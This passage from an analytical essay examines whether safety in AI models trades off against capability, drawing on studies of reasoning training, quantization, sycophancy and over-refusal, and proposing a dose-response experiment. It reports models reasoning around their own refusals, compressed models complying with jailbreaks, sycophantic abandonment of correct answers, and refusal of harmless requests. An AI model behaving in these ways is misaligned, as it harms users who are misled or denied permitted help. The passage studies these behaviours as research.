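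change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

The averages and the covariance are taken over the original model's own patterns of response. If its more successful patterns are no more or less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. The covariance between capability and safety across different models doesn't appear in the formula.

However, the formula applies to success and safety on the same request. In practice, developers reward a model for solving mathematics problems and worry about how it responds to requests from criminals. The theory doesn't explain how the mathematics training affects those responses.

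The 3-point average improvement is also misleading, because much of it comes from a mathematics model that began with a very high rate of harmful answers. On the largest test set, with 1,000 requests, that model's rate fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one version and 38.0% in another. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter model that already had safety training rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, though it hardly changed on the four smaller sets. Two supervised versions of the 32-billion-parameter model reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

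Reinforcement learning seems to harm safety much less than supervised training does in these experiments, but it isn't always harmless. Yong and Bach found that some models trained only with reinforcement learning also reasoned their way around their own refusals.

Safety training may also miss some kinds of harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request stated openly in a long text, but refused less reliably when they had to work out the harmful aim from scattered fragments.

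### Storing a model with fewer bits

*Quantization* means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A weight usually takes 16 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes. With 4 bits per weight, it needs slightly more than 3.5 gigabytes and can run on a laptop.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose these are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2, an error of −0.034. Billions of small errors like this can change how the model behaves.

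People who compress a model often check only that its answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this check is enough to show that the model is still safe. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from four families, with between 1 billion and about 7 billion parameters each. The formats range from 16 bits down to roughly 2 and include two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

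Kadadekar measured quality by how closely answers matched reference answers, in meaning and in wording, and by how coherent they were. The safety tests covered refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. The study paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, using both raw scores and changes from the uncompressed model. For every pairing, the correlation was positive within some models and negative within others. For example, as refusal of harmful requests rose, similarity in meaning to the reference answers tended to rise in three models and fall in the other three.

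These data allow a direct comparison that most studies of released models don't, because a researcher can calculate the pooled correlation and the within-model correlations from the same observations. A made-up example shows how far apart they can be:

| Format | Model A: quality | Model A: refusal | Model B: quality | Model B: refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 80 | 90% | 60 | 50% |
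| 4 bits | 78 | 85% | 61 | 40% |
| 2 bits | 76 | 80% | 62 | 30% |

The correlation is +1 within model A and −1 within model B. Over all six rows it is +0.95, because A is better than B on both measures. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure is misleading for B, whose versions refuse less reliably when their answers are better. Kadadekar shows the actual pooled correlations only as colours on a chart, so their exact sizes are unclear.

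A split on all 36 pairings is close to what chance would produce. If none of the six models had any relationship, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A pairing would then have both signs with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 97%, so about 35 of the 36 would split. The result makes a strong relationship in the same direction within every model unlikely, but it doesn't establish that any two models have opposite relationships, especially with so few formats for each model.

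Individual compressed models provide better evidence. In nine cases, the meaning-based quality score improved or fell by less than 2 points, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points:

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | About 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
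| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth case narrowly missed the cutoff for quality. By contrast, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B got worse at both quality and safety. These changes are large enough to suggest that compression affects models differently.

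Llama 3.2 1B probably scored 8 points higher after rounding because it wrote in a style closer to the reference answers, not because it got better. The quality score is therefore only a rough guide to capability, and the table doesn't show that losing safety made the model more capable.

The safety scores have problems too. For one compressed model, counting refusals by searching for standard phrases gave a result 65 points away from the one obtained using a judging model. A second judging model agreed with the first on 90% of answers and didn't change the classification of any of the ten cases, but no people checked them. None of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across compression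 methods.

### Which rounding error, and not how much

Kadadekar's results don't show whether refusal is sensitive to any disturbance of the weights or to particular rounding errors. Kaya (2026) tested this on three small models in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* and found that 4-bit compression had two opposing effects.

When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A smaller set of human labels put the increase at about 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Without those opening words, the compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third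 model, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear change.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors in the two affected models with random errors of the same size, which had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling the errors scaled the change roughly in proportion. With errors half the normal size, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

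This is the best evidence that the particular pattern of errors matters, and it helps explain why studies disagree. Llama-3.2-3B refused far fewer harmful requests after AWQ compression in Kadadekar's tests, but Kaya's AWQ version showed no clear change. The two studies used different software and different prompts.

### Side effects and the frontier

People compress models to save memory, not to trade safety for capability, and both can get worse. The compressed model also uses less memory, so the two versions don't belong on the same frontier. Kadadekar's data show how a pooled correlation can mislead, but they provide little evidence about how much capability a model would lose if it were made safer.

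Reasoning training is closer to the tradeoff people worry about, because developers do it to gain capability and sometimes lose safety. But the loss may be a side effect of how they did the training. The original s1.1-7B was very unsafe, and Yong and Bach made a much safer version that scored equally well by adding 50 examples. The original was therefore below the frontier, at least on the abilities they tested. Zhu and colleagues' repair is weaker evidence of this, because it may have undone some of the reasoning gains.

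As with the safety tax, the loss from any one method is only an upper bound on the unavoidable loss. Even in compression, some losses can be avoided without using more memory. Kaya tested two formats that both use 5 bits per weight, counting the extra data needed for rounding, and only one of them made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies more often.

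## What comparisons across models are good for

Experiments on single models mostly use small models that anyone can download, because outsiders can't retrain the ones that companies sell. But outsiders can test those commercial models, and for some purposes comparing finished models works better than experimenting on a single model, or is the only option.

### Forecasting which problems will remain

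Ren and colleagues use their correlations mainly to decide what safety researchers should work on. They argue that if a safety score rises with capability, later models will probably do better on it anyway, so researchers should focus on problems that will persist as models grow. They would also judge a new safety technique partly by whether larger models automatically come out safer once developers adopt it. A natural way to check this is to test models of several sizes trained with the technique.

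The forecast can be accurate even if capability doesn't cause safety, but only if next year's models are built in roughly the same way as this year's, including a similar amount of safety work.

Even then, the correlation predicts the average of many models much better than it predicts any one of them. If capability and safety have a correlation of r, the errors of a straight-line forecast have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the safety scores. This ratio is 60% for a correlation of 0.8, 87% for 0.5 and 95% for 0.3.

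A correlation also doesn't show how much a score will rise as models become more capable, and MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models. A coauthor of the forum post by Khoja and colleagues wrote that in such cases, targeted safety work usually raises the score much more than extra capability does.

### Did the forecast work for sycophancy?

Among the chat models of 2024, scores for avoiding sycophancy had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models flattered users more. Khoja and colleagues did not expect this trend to continue. They noted in a footnote that TruthfulQA scores had tracked scale less closely among weaker models than among the 2024 models, and they thought it reasonable to expect the same shift for sycophancy.

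Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with an answer that the user proposed. They measured sycophancy as the share of a model's right answers that it dropped when the user proposed a wrong one. As they expected, more accurate models tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.73 between accuracy and the sycophancy rate. With the sign flipped so that higher means safer, the correlation is +0.73, compared with −0.67 two years earlier.

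The two tests are too different to show that the trend has reversed. Seo and colleagues note that most earlier work on sycophancy used subjective or disputed questions, where a model has no firm answer to keep. On factual questions, greater knowledge is a direct reason for a model to keep its answer. Four of the 14 models also belong to the Llama 3 family, which was already in the 2024 study, so the set isn't entirely new.

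The improvement with size was strongest between 1 and 10 billion parameters and then levelled off, so it is a poor basis for forecasts about the largest models. Larger models were also no better at correcting their own wrong answers when the user suggested a different wrong answer.

Other tests give other answers:

- *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 of 100 problems and the much weaker GPT-3.5 in none, apparently because GPT-3.5 couldn't construct an argument for it. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time.
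- In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3 gave in to false pressure 18% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 13%. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4.1 had little room left to agree more.
- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies 60 messages from a user who was leaning one way on a decision, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. It measured what share of the points a model raised supported the user's leaning, and found no significant trend since 2024 (p = 0.136).

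Models from the same period also differ a lot. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's stated belief in a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means the model's stated belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Among leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored +1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored +28. Their scores rose to +19 and +70 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim, instead of discussing it. A forecast for "the next generation" is of limited use if results depend this much on the developer.

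None of these studies ran the 2024 test on 2026 models, which would directly check whether the old correlation still holds. The evidence so far supports the expectation that the correlation wouldn't last, at least for factual questions, and suggests that "sycophancy" is too broad a category to forecast with one number.

Such forecasts are also hard to judge because acting on them can make them look wrong. If researchers take Ren and colleagues' advice and work on whatever seems to be getting worse, it may stop getting worse.

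A forecast based on comparisons across models may also fail to hold within a single model. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that individual models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate, the opposite of the pattern across models in Seo and colleagues' study.

### Showing that something better is possible

If one model beats another on both capability and safety, the weaker one probably wasn't at the limit of what developers could achieve. Two models are enough to make this argument, and it doesn't depend on a correlation between capability and safety.

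Wang and colleagues provide an example with two OpenAI models. On the GPQA science exam, o3-mini scored 77.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%. On AgentHarm, o3-mini had a safety score of 0.77 and GPT-4.1 had one of 0.60. The argument then goes:

1. The two scores measure the capability and safety that matter, and the differences aren't noise.
2. o3-mini exists, so its combination of scores is attainable.
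3. OpenAI could have attained that combination with the budget and knowledge it had for GPT-4.1.
4. Therefore GPT-4.1 was below the frontier.

Only the second premise is beyond dispute. The first is doubtful because two scores leave a lot out. The gap on AgentHarm is fairly large, about seven of its 44 tasks. But o3-mini refused 30% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Of the other models Wang and colleagues tested, only Claude 3 Haiku refused more than 15%. If refusing harmless requests counts as a loss of capability, o3-mini may not be better in both safety and capability.

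Whether the third premise holds depends on whether the models' budget includes the computing power used to run them. The same company released o3-mini a few months before GPT-4.1, which suggests that the two had the same budget. But o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it uses extra computing power for every question.

If all the premises hold, the conclusion refutes the claim that GPT-4.1 had to be less safe because of how capable it was. It doesn't follow that the next improvement in GPT-4.1's safety would leave its capability intact. Suppose a model scores 65 on capability and 60 on safety, and a rival scores 75 on both. The weaker model's developer could spend a year building something as good as the rival, or it could add refusal training this week and end up at 62 on capability and 70 on safety. The refusal training would reduce capability by 3 points, however far the model is from the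 frontier.

The argument is also least useful for the best models. No model in Wang and colleagues' comparison beats o3-mini on both scores, so the comparison can't show whether o3-mini could have been safer without being less capable. Companies at the front of the field usually have no model to compare theirs with that is both safer and more capable.

### Estimating the frontier from a scatter of models

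A more ambitious idea is to plot every released model and treat the outer edge of the cloud as the frontier. Economists do something similar when they estimate how much a factory could produce from the output of the best factories. The simplest estimate of the best safety attainable at capability c is the highest safety score among models that are at least that capable:

F(c) = max { s_i : c_i ≥ c },

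where c_i and s_i are the capability and safety scores of model i.

On Wang and colleagues' 18 models, with GPQA for capability and AgentHarm for safety, o3-mini beats 14 of the other 17 on both. That leaves four models on the edge:

| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.3 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 |

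The first two rows differ by 0.01 in safety and 30 points in science, but these figures should not be read as the rate at which safety trades off against science. A difference of 0.01 is less than half of one AgentHarm task, and the smallest Llama model may have a high safety score because it is incompetent. The apparent frontier consists of one good model and three weak ones.

Noise pushes the estimated edge outwards, because random error has usually raised the highest score in a group. Suppose ten models all have a true safety of 80, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten scores will average about 84.6. With 40 models it will average about 86.5, so adding models makes the problem worse. A simple remedy is to retest the top-scoring models on new questions.

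Missing variants make the edge appear further in than it is, because a developer's best combination of safety and capability may be one it never released or never made. Noise causes an error in the opposite direction, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel.

Unequal budgets distort the slope of the edge. Take the two developers from the earlier example, who each give up one point of capability per point of safety. The richer one's scores can add up to 140 and the poorer one's to 100. Suppose the richer one releases a model with capability 100 and safety 40, and the poorer one releases a model with capability 30 and safety 70. Both models are on the edge. Moving from the first to the second gains 30 points of safety and loses 70 of capability, so each point of safety seems to require giving up 2.3 points of capability instead of 1. If they instead release models at (70, 70) and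 (50, 50), as they did before, only the first is on the edge, and there seems to be no tradeoff.

A method called *stochastic frontier analysis* deals with part of this. It fits

s_i = f(c_i) + v_i − u_i,

where f is the frontier, v_i is measurement noise, and u_i is the amount by which model i falls short, which can't be negative. Noise scatters models on both sides of the frontier and shortfalls only on one, so the method can separate them by how lopsided the scatter is. But it needs an assumption about the distribution of the shortfalls, and a few dozen models are too few to check it. It also can't detect a shortfall that every developer shares, such as a better training method that nobody has discovered.

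The edge of the observed models is most useful as a lower bound. When the models have similar training compute and running costs and have been retested, it shows combinations of safety and capability that can be attained at that budget. The true frontier could be anywhere beyond it.

### How many models a correlation needs

All of these uses except the existence argument need a reasonable number of models. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured across 20 independent models will fall between −0.44 and +0.44 in 95% of samples, so a study of that size can easily show a moderate correlation by chance.

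To plan a study, researchers convert the correlation to atanh(r), which is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Estimates of this quantity have a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. Detecting a true correlation r with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, therefore takes about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))²

models. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

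| True correlation | Independent models needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

Detecting a rank correlation of 0.3 takes slightly more models, about 90. The formula also gives 0.62 as the smallest correlation that a study of 18 models can reliably detect, which matches the figure Wang and colleagues report for their own study.

These numbers assume independent models, and models from one developer share data, staff and methods. Suppose each developer contributes m models, and that shares ρ_C and ρ_S of the variance in capability and safety lie between developers. When the two scores are unrelated, the variance of the estimated correlation grows by a factor of roughly

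1 + (m − 1)ρ_C ρ_S.

With five models per developer and both shares at 0.5, the factor is 2. Forty models then provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the number of models needed rises from the table's 85 to 170. There may not be 170 suitable models, and there certainly aren't many independent developers. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models come from eight developers, and the 41 models in Wang and colleagues' expanded set come from 12.

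After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and a jailbreak test across 19 models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.38 to 0.89. When the researchers resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval was wider, at 0.17 to 0.97.

Longer tests would hardly improve these comparisons. Wang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in one model's score on five tests, and it was at most a quarter of the spread between models. The comparisons are limited by the small number of developers, which researchers can't easily increase.

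### An experiment that combines both kinds of evidence

Researchers can make more variants, however. A better design would start from several base models and give each of them several amounts of safety training. For example:

1. Choose six base models, say two sizes from each of three families.
2. Give every copy 4,000 training examples, of which 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 are about safety and the rest are neutral. The copies with no safety examples are the neutral-data control.
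3. Train four copies of each model at each dose, with the dose, the choice of examples and their order assigned at random. This makes 120 runs.
4. Test every copy, and the six untouched models, on capability, safety and harmless requests.

Write d for the share of safety examples, from 0 to 1. For base model i, the analysis fits

capability = α_i + β_i d + error
safety = γ_i + δ_i d + error.

Each model has its own starting levels and slopes. β_i is the change in capability from replacing all the neutral data with safety data, and −β_i/δ_i is the capability lost per point of safety gained. Botas and colleagues similarly calculate the Pander Score by fitting a separate line for each claim and averaging the slopes.

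The correlation between α_i and γ_i is the ordinary cross-model correlation. Six models are far too few to estimate it, since chance could produce anything between about −0.81 and +0.81. Researchers can instead estimate this correlation from released models and use the experiment to estimate the slopes.

If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment measures each model's β_i to within about 2.5 points and the average of the six to within about 1. That is precise enough to rule out losses as large as those in some of the early refusal-training experiments. Predicting the loss for a seventh model is harder. If the true losses vary between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for models in general is uncertain by about 2.5 points. Extra runs on the same six models would barely reduce that uncertainty, so the money is better spent on testing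 more base models.

The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Capability falls with dose in every model | This safety training has a real cost, even if safer released models are also more capable. |
| Capability stays level in every model, with narrow margins of error | This safety training costs little, up to the largest dose tested. |
| Capability rises with dose | The safety tax is negative for this method. |
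| Capability falls in some models only | No single price exists. The next step is to see whether size or family explains the difference. |
| Capability stays level and then drops | Moderate safety training is cheap and extreme amounts aren't. A curve should replace the straight line. |
| Every copy, including the controls, does worse than its untouched model | Further training does damage whatever the data are about. |
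| Exam scores hold up but refusals of harmless requests rise | The cost is over-refusal, which the exams miss. |
| Safety doesn't rise with dose | The safety training failed, so the experiment can't measure a price. |
| The margins of error are wide | The question is still open, and "no significant loss" would be a misleading summary. |

Researchers could also compare the slopes with the models' starting capability. If the loss shrinks steadily from the smallest base model to the largest, that is some reason to expect a small loss in the much larger models that companies sell. This would be an extrapolation, which a company could check by testing a few doses on its own model.
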